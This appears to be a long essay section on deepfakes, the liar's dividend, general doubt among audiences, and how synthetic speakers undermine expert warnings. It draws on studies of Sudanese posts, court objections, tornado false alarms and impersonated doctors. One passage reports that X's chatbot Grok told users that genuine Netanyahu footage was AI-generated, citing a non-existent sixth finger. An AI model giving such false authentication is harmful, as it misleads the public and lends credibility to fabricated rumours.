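In March 2024, an Israeli news presenter shared an AI-generated recording in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, appeared to discuss attacking civilians and occupying their homes. Of 106 replies, 82% expressed distrust of the post. Few of those who distrusted it seem to have recognised that the recording was fake. AI use made up only 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed identified in their replies, while distrust of the presenter made up 37%. Another 16% came from people who accepted the recording but disputed the presenter's account of it, for example by defending the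 army's use of the buildings.

The other post tried to exploit the liar's dividend. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had generated a leaked conversation in which he and others discussed the 2018 revolution and prominent politicians. Investigators found the recording authentic. Of 105 replies, 91% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and only two accepted it.

Many people argued that AI could not yet produce the overlapping voices and inside jokes on the recording. That was reasonable in 2023, but the argument weakens as voice cloning improves. Others said that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking, which is an argument about motive and doesn't depend on the technology. Still others relied on his poor reputation, which suggests that a more trusted politician might have got away with the same lie.

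Mohamed concludes that people's political views and their opinions of the source mattered more than any skill at detecting AI. The replies fit that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about the Sudanese public, because people who reply to political posts are not typical of it and the most-liked replies reflect what other users wanted to endorse.

### Leaders who had to prove they were alive

False claims about AI worked better against Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who leads the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army. Early in the war, the army's supporters said he was dead and new footage of him was fake. Deepfake detection did not support the claim about the footage. Yet in a survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports, which Mohamed cites, 47% of the 378 people who had since seen a video of Hemedti either distrusted it or were unsure. The rumour helped the army's side because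 a force looks weaker when its leader seems to be dead.

Unlike Ardol, the people who spread this rumour were not trying to excuse their own words, and some of them probably believed it. Many of those who heard it wanted it to be true. The army benefited, but it is hard to say how much of that benefit came from lying.

On 12 March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave his first press conference since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. Social media users circulated a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and some concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, counted five on each hand. The fact-checking site BOOM reports that Grok, X's chatbot, nonetheless told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the extra finger as evidence.

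Netanyahu responded with a video from a coffee shop, in which he held up his hands, but this and each later video gave sceptics more details to dispute. The American Israelite reports that users questioned how the coffee moved in his cup and, in a further video, noticed a ring that seemed to vanish. PolitiFact describes another video, posted on 17 March, in which he joked with the American ambassador about his five fingers.

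Two Northwestern University researchers used software to analyse Netanyahu's videos and got mixed results, PolitiFact reports. But they found that a payment terminal in the shop showed a date in 2026, which contradicted a claim that the footage was from 2024.

Iran had the clearest interest in the rumour that Netanyahu was dead. IBTimes UK's *The 'Five-Finger' Strategy* reports that Iranian state media carried a headline saying the Revolutionary Guard would pursue and kill Netanyahu "if he is still alive". It is unclear who started the rumour or how many people believed it. It could not last long while he kept appearing in public, but it forced him to spend several days proving he was alive. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that verifying everything is "incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it".

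According to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video showing Gabon's president looking healthy was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup there.

These cases support the first half of premise 3. People do exploit doubt about genuine recordings, and they seem to do best when their audience already wants to believe them and cannot easily check. The cases can't show how often the tactic works, and they may understate its success. If a false denial worked completely, everyone would remember the genuine recording as a deepfake, so it would not be listed here.

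### Objections in court

Unlike a politician, who has to persuade voters, someone who calls a recording fake in court can gain without persuading anyone. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, examines this problem at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. Dashti uses the term *synthetic doubt* for a challenge claiming that AI may have generated or altered digital evidence. Even if the judges reject the challenge, it may delay the trial, force the other side to pay for experts, or give the accused's supporters a claim to repeat in public.

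Challenging a video costs far less than authenticating it. Suppose authentication costs $10,000 per video and the prosecution has 200 videos. The defence could challenge them all in a few pages, and the prosecution would need $2 million to answer.

Footage of atrocities is especially easy to challenge. Witnesses often send it through messaging apps that strip out the data showing when and where they filmed it, and platforms may delete the original because it is violent. Investigators can prove that a file has not changed since they collected it, but that does not show that it was genuine when uploaded. Detection software cannot reliably resolve the doubt either, because compression and poor filming conditions can make it flag authentic footage as fake.

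Judges cannot simply ignore such objections, since some evidence really will be fake. Nor can they require the accused to prove that a video is fake, because the court's founding treaty forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti proposes a middle course in three stages:

1. The side that offers a video explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in as much detail as its importance to the case requires.
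2. The side that objects gives a specific reason for suspicion, such as a record of the file's origin that contradicts the witness's account. It is not enough to say that AI can fake videos.
3. If the reason is specific enough, the judges examine the video more closely. They may order further disclosure or expert analysis, give the video less weight, or exclude it.

In the example above, the prosecution's bill would fall to $100,000 if the defence had specific reasons to challenge only ten of the videos. Dashti adds that judges should not dismiss an objection as too vague if the objector would need the original file to make it specific and the other side holds that file.

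The proposal was untested when Dashti wrote, because the ICC had not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. It would probably stop the challenges that take the least effort. A wealthy defendant could still pay someone to find a specific oddity in each video. Ordinary phones now use AI to enhance what they record, so videos would often contain one.

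## Whether knowing about fakes makes people distrust everything

In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence that the video had been manipulated. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", as Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) recount in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. Unlike a politician who exploits the liar's dividend, the police apparently believed what they said. According to the second half of premise 3, audiences in general become more sincerely doubtful, as the police were.

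*General doubt* is lower belief in all content, even genuine content, because any of it might be synthetic. It is easy to mistake for better judgement because both lead people to believe fewer fakes. The table gives invented results for a viewer who judges equal numbers of genuine and fake clips. The last column shows how many mistakes the same viewer would make in a feed of 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake.

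| Viewer | Fakes believed | Genuine clips believed | Detection accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Mistakes in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | 220 |
| More doubtful | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.6 | 580 |
| More discerning | 30% | 80% | 75% | 1.4 | 205 |
| More discerning and more doubtful | 20% | 70% | 75% | 1.4 | 295 |

The doubtful viewer falls for far fewer fakes but is no better at telling them from genuine clips, and makes more than twice as many mistakes in the feed. The viewer in the bottom row is much better at telling them apart than at the start but makes more mistakes, because most clips in the feed are genuine and this viewer now rejects more of them.

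### Warnings about deepfakes

In 2020, Ternovski and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether warnings make people disbelieve real videos. In the first, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. The 1,396 participants saw either the real recording or a deepfake version. About half also saw a notice above the video warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

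Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 for the real recording. The difference between these increases could easily be due to chance, but the warning clearly did not help people tell the deepfake from the real recording.

In the second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion, a true but little-known fact, by 14 percentage points.

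These effects are large for one short notice, but they probably overstate how much people doubt videos in general. A viewer could reasonably take a warning placed directly above a clip as a comment on that clip. Ternovski and colleagues also point out that people usually hear about deepfakes from the news, perhaps long before they see a particular video, and that the effect may fade by then.

Doubt about one clip could also spread to the media that carry it. To test this, researchers in Britain, whose work Ternovski and colleagues cite, showed 2,005 people a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Some participants saw the whole video, which ends by revealing that it is fake, and others saw clips that stopped before the reveal. About 16% of participants believed that Obama had said it. But 35% to 37% of those who saw the shortened clips were unsure, compared with 27.5%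 of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

The effect on trust was statistically significant but tiny. The shortened clips raised the share of people who were unsure by about 8.5 percentage points, and being unsure was associated with a drop of 0.175 points on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives an average drop of about 0.015 points. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, so the results cannot show whether seeing one lowers trust compared with seeing none.

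### Learning what AI can do

Later experiments found weaker effects when the warning was not attached to the item people had to judge. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment conducted in November 2023 with 897 Canadian participants. Some watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video about using the same tools to make art, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, half of them genuine, had happened.

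People who had watched the disinformation video were roughly four percentage points more likely to call an item false. The increase was about the same for genuine and fake items. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who saw no video, so they had become slightly more suspicious but no more accurate. After the art video, the increase in "false" answers was smaller and not statistically significant.

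Even the four-point rise is less certain than it looks. The test that detected it treated some 7,000 answers as independent, although each participant gave eight of them. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a bias score for each person, the groups did not differ significantly. People unfamiliar with generative AI were also more likely to call items false than those who knew about it. We would expect the opposite if merely knowing about the technology created general doubt, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

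Seeing AI videos may have a stronger effect than hearing about them. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people either AI-generated or human-made videos, then showed both groups human-made ones. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgements, even though the researchers had clearly disclosed which videos were synthetic. This sequence resembles a social media feed that mixes AI-generated and human-made videos. But since all the later videos were human-made, the experiment could not show whether people had also become better at spotting fakes.

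The doubts people report can differ considerably from how they judge actual items. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they could not decide whether an image was real. Of those who had judged images of everyday life, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those who had judged more sensitive scenes. Yet both groups had correctly accepted about 80% of the real images. Despite their reported suspicion, people in the second group had been too trusting, calling only about 30% of all their images AI-generated when half were.

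Researchers can also see general doubt where there is none. Sarfraz and colleagues report that their participants recognised only 64% of real videos as real, and attribute this to a tendency to doubt authentic footage. But overall accuracy was 60%, so participants did worse on the fakes and, if anything, leaned slightly towards judging videos real. They rejected many real videos because they found them hard to tell from fakes.

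### Advice that improves judgement

Some advice helps people recognise fakes without making them doubt everything. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), researchers gave people short tips for recognising AI-generated images of cities, groups of people and nature. Participants became better at telling real images from fake ones and did not become more sceptical of the real ones.

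An earlier study that trained people to spot fake faces made them more suspicious of real ones. The researchers suspected this was because the training lacked real images, not because it taught people about flaws. This is plausible, since someone who practises only on fakes learns mainly to answer "fake". In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, people who had seen a few examples recognised 56% of AI images, up from 42%, and also accepted 82% of real ones, up from 78%.

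If a warning doesn't help people tell real from fake, they can do little except believe less. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that deepfakes could still influence people who had been warned about them. A poor warning can therefore reduce belief in genuine videos without stopping fakes from influencing people.

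### How long doubt lasts

Nearly all these experiments measured doubt within minutes. Researchers cited by Tulin and colleagues waited longer in a 2024 study of misinformation in general. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts that contained fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, each of which had two versions. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims.

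In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, but four also lowered belief in true ones. Four of the six also lowered belief in true claims in Poland, while none had a clear effect in Hong Kong. Only the American fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones. Even where people doubted a few more claims, their trust in institutions such as the media, scientists and government mostly stayed the same.

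When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. This makes it unlikely that a single warning does lasting damage. Years of warnings still might, but none of these experiments tested that. People may also have already become more doubtful before the experiments began. Tulin's participants called 54% of the news items false when only half were, but without an earlier group to compare them with, we can't tell whether AI contributed.

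### Suspicion between people

People may also become suspicious of one another. In a 2019 study of Airbnb host profiles, Jakesch and other researchers told some participants that AI had written all the profiles, and others that people had written them all. The two groups trusted the hosts about equally. But participants who thought they were seeing a mixture had less trust in hosts whose profiles they believed were AI-written.

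This suggests that people seem to penalise AI writing when other hosts appear to have written their own profiles, rather than disliking it in general. Using AI may then look like a lack of effort or honesty. People trust some hosts less and others more, instead of distrusting them all, but they will often distrust hosts who wrote their own profiles. In Jakesch's later experiments with self-descriptions, readers mistook nearly half of the human-written texts for AI writing.

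Suspicion can also extend to other users. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) studied comments from users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and found that many questioned whether the other commenters were real. Some took off-topic remarks, such as arguments about religion under a video of a cat, as a sign of automation. This is a poor clue, because people also post off-topic remarks. Sora's users see far more synthetic content than most people do, so their comments don't show how common such suspicion is elsewhere.

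The effect of disclosing AI use seems to depend on what readers are asked to accept. In two American experiments with 7,579 people, every label tested on misleading AI-generated images lowered belief in them. But Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling political messages as AI-generated did not stop people from believing them, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*. This may be because readers can weigh an argument for a policy themselves, whereas a picture is evidence of an event only if it has the right origin. If so, disclosing an AI origin should weaken a warning that rests on the speaker's knowledge more than one whose reasoning readers can follow.

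### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but they held that production had never been the main constraint. False stories were already plentiful and mostly free, yet the average internet user consumed very little of them, because most people prefer a few mainstream outlets and have limited attention. They estimated that to shift the balance toward misleading content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content. They also warned that excessive alarm could itself reduce trust in accurate news.

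The argument about demand still holds up fairly well, since it depends on what people want to read and not on how good the fakes are. Later experiments also give some support to the warning about alarm. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025) cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. With that many people worried, general doubt could spread even if most of them rarely saw a fake.

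Other parts of Simon and colleagues' argument now look weaker. They said better fakes would change little because Photoshop had long been able to produce convincing ones, but Photoshop could not imitate a named expert's voice or answer questions. They also called it entirely speculative that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale, but Kleinert found that people can feel closer to a disguised AI than to a human partner, which makes it much less far-fetched.

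Their evidence also came mainly from rich democracies, as they acknowledge, and from average news diets. A low average does little to help an expert impersonated by dozens of fake channels, but it does count against the idea that the typical reader has good reason to distrust a mainstream newspaper.

### Readers who turned to a newspaper they trusted

If people doubt what they see online, they may rely more on sources they already know. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short quizzes for the newspaper. In one quiz, they tried to pick out the AI-generated picture in each of three pairs. In the other, they tried to identify where news pictures had been taken.

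Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, compared with 88% on the other quiz. After the AI quiz, readers were considerably more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations on an overall index, and they also trusted public broadcasters, a tabloid, social media and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself less.

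Trust in the newspaper hardly changed in absolute terms. Readers who took the other quiz rated it 2.9 on a scale that ended at 3, and the AI quiz lowered that rating by about 0.02. Since most readers gave the top score, the survey had little room to record a rise.

The readers' later behavior suggests the opposite. Over the following three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site about 2.5% more often than the others. The increase then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, which amounts to about a third fewer cancellations.

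Campante and colleagues explain how trust in a source can fall while its value rises. Suppose 2% of a good newspaper's reports and 20% of strangers' posts are wrong, and fakes raise these figures to 3% and 40%. A reader should now trust both less. But choosing the newspaper over strangers' posts now avoids 37 errors in every 100 items, up from 18, so the reader has more reason to pay for it. The newspaper's value rises only if it is better than strangers at keeping fakes out.

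The experiment is the best available evidence on this question because it recorded what people did as well as what they said. However, the newspaper raised the alarm itself, which may have impressed readers. A warning from elsewhere might not have led them to return to it. The doubt seems to have been temporary. In a survey of a different sample in February 2026, the researchers found no effect on concern or trust. That survey was large enough to detect the original rise in concern, but too small to rule out a fall in trust as slight as the original one.

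The evidence suggests that readers like these respond to learning about fakes by relying on sources they know, rather than by distrusting everything. But they already trusted the newspaper almost completely, and about half were over 60. Even among them, the extra visits came from people who already read it heavily, while light readers visited no more than before.

The outlook is less reassuring for people without such a source. *It's All Fake News* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who grew sceptical of news outlets turned to alternative channels. These people still trust some sources, but any who leave a broadcaster for an anonymous account are trusting a speaker who is much easier to fake.

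## What synthetic speakers do to expert warnings

According to premise 4, expert warnings depend on the speaker's identity, so they lose more trust than most speech does when people doubt who is speaking. But some of the things laypeople can know about an expert are much easier to fake than others.

### Five ways to judge an expert

Goldman, who published the barn example, later asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), interests and biases, and track records. The table shows what a deceiver can do to each.

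| Evidence | With an impersonation | With an invented expert | With multiplied speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Attach a weak argument to a respected name | Answer every objection fluently | Stage a debate and write both sides |
| Agreement | Enlist real experts without their knowledge | Add an opinion that nobody holds | Make one opinion look like many |
| Appraisal | Borrow genuine credentials | Claim false degrees and posts | Supply colleagues who vouch for each other |
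| Interests | Hide a sponsor behind an independent expert | Hide a sponsor behind someone with no history | Make a paid campaign look spontaneous |
| Track record | Borrow a good record, or spoil it | Make up past successes | Make many predictions and keep the lucky ones |

A good argument protects people from all of this only if they can follow it, and most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still notice when one expert in a debate rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of who knows more, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Language models have made it much easier to give that impression.

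Agreement is the evidence that multiplied speakers threaten most directly. Suppose that expert X warns of a danger and expert Y then gives the same warning. Goldman shows that Y's warning adds something only if

P(Y warns | X warns, danger real) > P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)

A follower who repeats everything a guru believes fails this condition. A follower who repeats only 40% of it also fails if the choice of what to repeat has nothing to do with whether it is true. Synthetic speakers who read from one script are followers of this kind.

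Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each expert warns with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not, independently of the others. Someone who starts 5% confident that the danger is real should be 17% confident after one warning, 46% after two and almost certain after ten. If nine of the ten speakers just repeat the other one, that person should be only 17% confident, the same as after one warning.

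The possibility of fakes also makes genuine agreement less persuasive. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody fakes the whole group of experts, whether or not the danger exists, and that real and fake groups never appear together. Ten unanimous warnings should then leave the listener only about 38% confident that the danger exists, and two should leave them about 41% confident. Agreement among ten independent experts is normally so persuasive because they would almost never all be wrong together. But a deceiver who can fake two experts can fake ten almost as easily, so the additional speakers don't help rule out a fake.

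Checking a speaker's credentials with a third party works better against invented experts than against impersonation. The speaker doesn't control a medical register or a university's staff page, so an invented doctor won't be listed there, but a real doctor who is being impersonated will be, along with their qualifications.

Laypeople can often learn about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who paid for a report can allow for this without understanding the drugs. When a company speaks through an apparently independent doctor, the reader no longer knows who paid.

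Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

An impersonator can spoil an expert's track record. If an expert has been right about eight of ten predictions and an impersonator adds ten more, of which one comes true, people who cannot tell the two apart will think the expert was right nine times in 20. A deceiver can also manufacture a good record from luck. If 1,024 invented forecasters each give a different combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, exactly one will be right every time, and the deceiver can delete the others. Goldman points out that lucky guesses are unlikely when a question has thousands of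 possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient. They are more likely with warnings, because whether a danger is real is a yes-or-no question.

### What sets warnings apart

Warnings often give people less of Goldman's evidence than other expert speech does. The person who discovers a danger may never have spoken in public before. The public can check a weather forecaster's predictions every day, but a forecast of something unprecedented has no earlier cases to be judged by. If people act on it and nothing happens, they may not know whether they prevented a disaster or responded to a false alarm.

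People can't observe many of the dangers that experts warn about. They can check a fire alarm by looking for smoke, but water that looks clear and has no taste may still contain the chemical they were warned about. An urgent warning may also leave no time to check who is speaking, and deceivers can claim urgency to prevent that check.

When authorities act on a false warning, they waste money, frighten people for nothing and lose credibility they may need for the next one. This gives people another reason to care who is behind a warning. The sociologist Mazur analysed 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, including warnings about DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills, to find early signs that distinguished the true ones from the false. Mazur considered where each alarm started, its main sponsors' biases and the kind of media coverage it received. Synthetic speakers can disguise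 an alarm's origin and its sponsors.

Other warnings hardly depend on any individual. Americans hear about tornadoes from sirens, broadcasters and phone alerts, and don't need to know the forecaster's name. They do need to know that the alert came from the weather service, but even a genuine alert can be wrong. In January 2018, Hawaii's real emergency system sent residents a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took more than 30 minutes to correct it, according to Policy Options. Better proof of the alert's source would have made residents more certain that a missile was coming.

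People also need a credible speaker to tell them that a danger has passed. Nautilus describes a woman who heard a siren and feared that she was about to drown. A passing driver told her that, according to a Facebook post, it was a false alarm. She wasn't sure whether to believe him until a sheriff came by and confirmed it. A forged all-clear during a real flood could do more harm than a forged warning when there is no flood.

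Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for warnings from little-known individuals about dangers that people can't see, especially when no institution backs them. It is much less plausible for warnings on official channels. Even for warnings of the first kind, the claim that they lose more than *most* speech is a matter of judgement. Financial and medical advice from strangers is also hard to check, and no study seems to have compared how far doubts about the speaker reduce belief in such advice and in warnings.

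### False alarms and forged alarms

Research on false alarms gives some idea of what forged warnings might do. The psychologist Breznitz studied false alarms in laboratory experiments, published in 1984, in which participants waited for an electric shock. In one version, they heard three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz found that false alarms had fairly strong and reliable effects on people's later reactions.

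In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows). With other factors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

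Casualty figures do not show whether people ignored the warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter, but they did not seem to know that the ratio was high. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although most areas had ratios above 50%.

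*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, did not confirm the link. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Together, the studies suggest that repeated false alarms may make people somewhat less responsive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. According to Lim and colleagues, about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Many people still shelter, so frequent false alarms do not necessarily stop the public from responding.

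A forecaster who warns more readily will raise more false alarms but miss fewer tornadoes. Forged warnings would add false alarms without reducing the misses. If a tornado follows 25 of every 100 real warnings, adding 100 forgeries would raise the false-alarm ratio from 75% to 87.5%, while the number of tornadoes people were warned about would stay at 25.

The effect would depend on whom people blame. When a real warning fails, that is evidence about the forecaster who gave it. A forgery is evidence only about the forger and the channel that carried it, but people who never learn that it was forged will count it against the forecaster anyway. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, reports that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce the response to later warnings if people understand why it happened. An agency could hardly give a better explanation than that it never issued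 the warning. But Mackie distinguishes one false alarm from repeated ones, and an agency or expert facing dozens of forgeries would have to get the explanation to each audience that saw one.

Trainor and colleagues give some reason to think that people would distinguish an expert's own false alarm from a forged one. Asked what a false alarm was, many people brought up, without prompting, whether the warning had been justified. Some excused a forecaster who had good reason to warn even though nothing happened. They might also excuse an expert who never gave the warning. The tornado results therefore apply best to forgeries that nobody exposes, and least to those that the supposed speaker quickly disowns.

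### How easily trust is lost

Research on trust suggests that disowning a forgery may not restore trust. In his 1993 paper *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that distrust, rather than public ignorance, explains much of the conflict over technological risks. He proposed that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear energy, people reported that bad news would lower their trust much more than good news would raise it.

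Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also examined whether people's existing beliefs could help explain it, since someone who already dislikes a technology may find bad news about it easier to accept. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear and food industries, which found that initial trust mattered as well as the type of news.

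These surveys concern bad news about the people responsible for managing a hazard. A forgery is bad news about the forger, so Slovic's asymmetry may not apply to an expert whom everyone recognises as the victim. It is more likely to apply if people believe the forgery or conclude that the expert's institution is careless. Because initial trust matters, a well-known expert would probably recover more easily than someone who first appears in the news as the subject of a deepfake.

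### Fake doctors, invented experts and disaster footage

Deceivers probably impersonate doctors more often than any other experts to sell things. An early review, *Strategies to counter disinformation for healthcare practitioners and policymakers*, noted that nobody had yet used deepfakes to target the medical community but told practitioners to prepare for it. In 2024, Stokel-Walker reported in *The BMJ* that scammers were using deepfakes of the British television doctors Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee to sell health products. Later that year, fake videos of experts from a diabetes institute in Melbourne promoted a supplement. Such fakes are now varied enough that Athni (2026) classifies them in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The paper treats them as a matter of patient safety and medical fraud as well as misinformation.

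The researcher Malkoç calls the underlying mechanism "embodied authority transfer", according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. The deceiver copies a clinician's face or voice, and the audience's trust in the clinician carries over to the false claim. The review argues that this may also damage the clinician's reputation and trust in health care more broadly. Both effects are plausible, but these cases do not measure them. Most of the cases are also advertisements, and a viewer who learns that a doctor never endorsed a pill may become warier of pills without losing trust in doctors.

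Established news outlets have quoted invented experts. In 2025, the British trade publication Press Gazette investigated a supposedly Oxford-educated psychologist quoted in national newspapers and magazines, and could not confirm her credentials or even that she existed. Journalists often get expert quotations by email from public relations services, so a deceiver may not need to fake a face or a voice. A fake expert in a newspaper is more worrying than one on an anonymous account when the public needs to judge a warning, because readers who have never heard of the expert reasonably assume that the newspaper has checked. The problem is also easier to fix, because a newspaper can call a university to confirm an expert's credentials.

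Synthetic footage can interfere with a warning even when it shows no expert. As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, AI-generated videos of destruction spread online, many with OpenAI's Sora watermark. A minister urged people to rely on official channels. Someone who has seen a fake flood video may hesitate to believe a real one later, or may decide to leave early. Cases like this show that such footage circulates during emergencies, but not which reaction is more common.

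The most relevant detection study, *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (Doss et al., 2023), tested five groups of American students, educators and other adults on genuine and deepfake videos about climate change. Depending on the group, 27% to 50% could not tell the genuine videos from the deepfakes. Adults and educators did worse than students, and people who trusted their sources of information more were more likely to be fooled. The study did not test whether people later trusted real climate scientists less.

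### Whether trust in real experts has fallen

If doubt about synthetic speakers had already badly damaged trust in experts, surveys might show it. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public interest. The share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in December 2021 and 73% in October 2023, and was 76% a year later.

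Most of that decline came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when few people had seen a convincing deepfake. The pandemic and the political arguments about it are much more likely causes. Confidence then rose slightly during a year in which synthetic media improved quickly. In a broader survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, Cologna and colleagues found fairly high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale. The data came from a single period, so they cannot show a trend.

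These figures are evidence against a general collapse of trust caused by fakes, at least up to 2024. They are weaker evidence about the present, because the best video generators came later. They also measure the wrong kind of trust for premise 4. If people increasingly doubt that the scientist in a particular video is real, trust in scientists as a group could stay at 76% while fewer people believe any given warning.

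A better test would compare experts who have been impersonated with similar experts who have not. Researchers could ask the same people how much they trusted each expert before and after the fakes spread, then show them a genuine warning. Without such evidence, the claim that synthetic speakers have already reduced trust in real experts remains unproven.

### A company that calls a warning fake

A company named in a warning could try to claim the liar's dividend by dismissing someone else's words as fake, whereas the politicians in Schiff and colleagues' experiments dismissed their own. Suppose a toxicologist posts a video saying that a factory has leaked solvent into a river, with photographs of dead fish. The company could say that the video was a deepfake or that the toxicologist did not exist. Or it could dispute only the photographs, saying that AI had generated them.

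A claim that a speaker is synthetic is easy to refute if the speaker is willing to appear. The toxicologist can repeat the warning on a university website, and colleagues can confirm that the video is genuine. Photographs of fish can't be confirmed this way, so the company would probably do better to attack those. It would do better still against an employee who had anonymously leaked an internal recording, because the employee could not vouch for it without risking dismissal.

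The company has an obvious interest in denying the leak, so by Goldman's standards its denial should carry little weight without specific evidence. It might therefore get an apparently independent analyst, real or invented, to raise the doubt. The false fact-check in Hameleers and Marquart's experiment lowered the credibility of a genuine climate speech in a similar way. The company would not have to persuade many people. If journalists held the story for a week while they checked the photographs, the company might get through a permit hearing in the meantime.

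It would also be a mistake to ignore every such denial. Someone who wants to drive down a company's share price has a motive to fake a warning about it, and the company would then be telling the truth. A reasonable way to treat both true and false denials would be to ask the company what exactly is wrong with the photographs, as Dashti proposes for objections in court. It is uncertain how well false denials work for companies, because the experiments on them have mostly concerned politicians.

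### A warning with its evidence withheld

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on their websites warning that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models, and the companies had told the US government. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so only a small group could check the warning. The weaknesses did not affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

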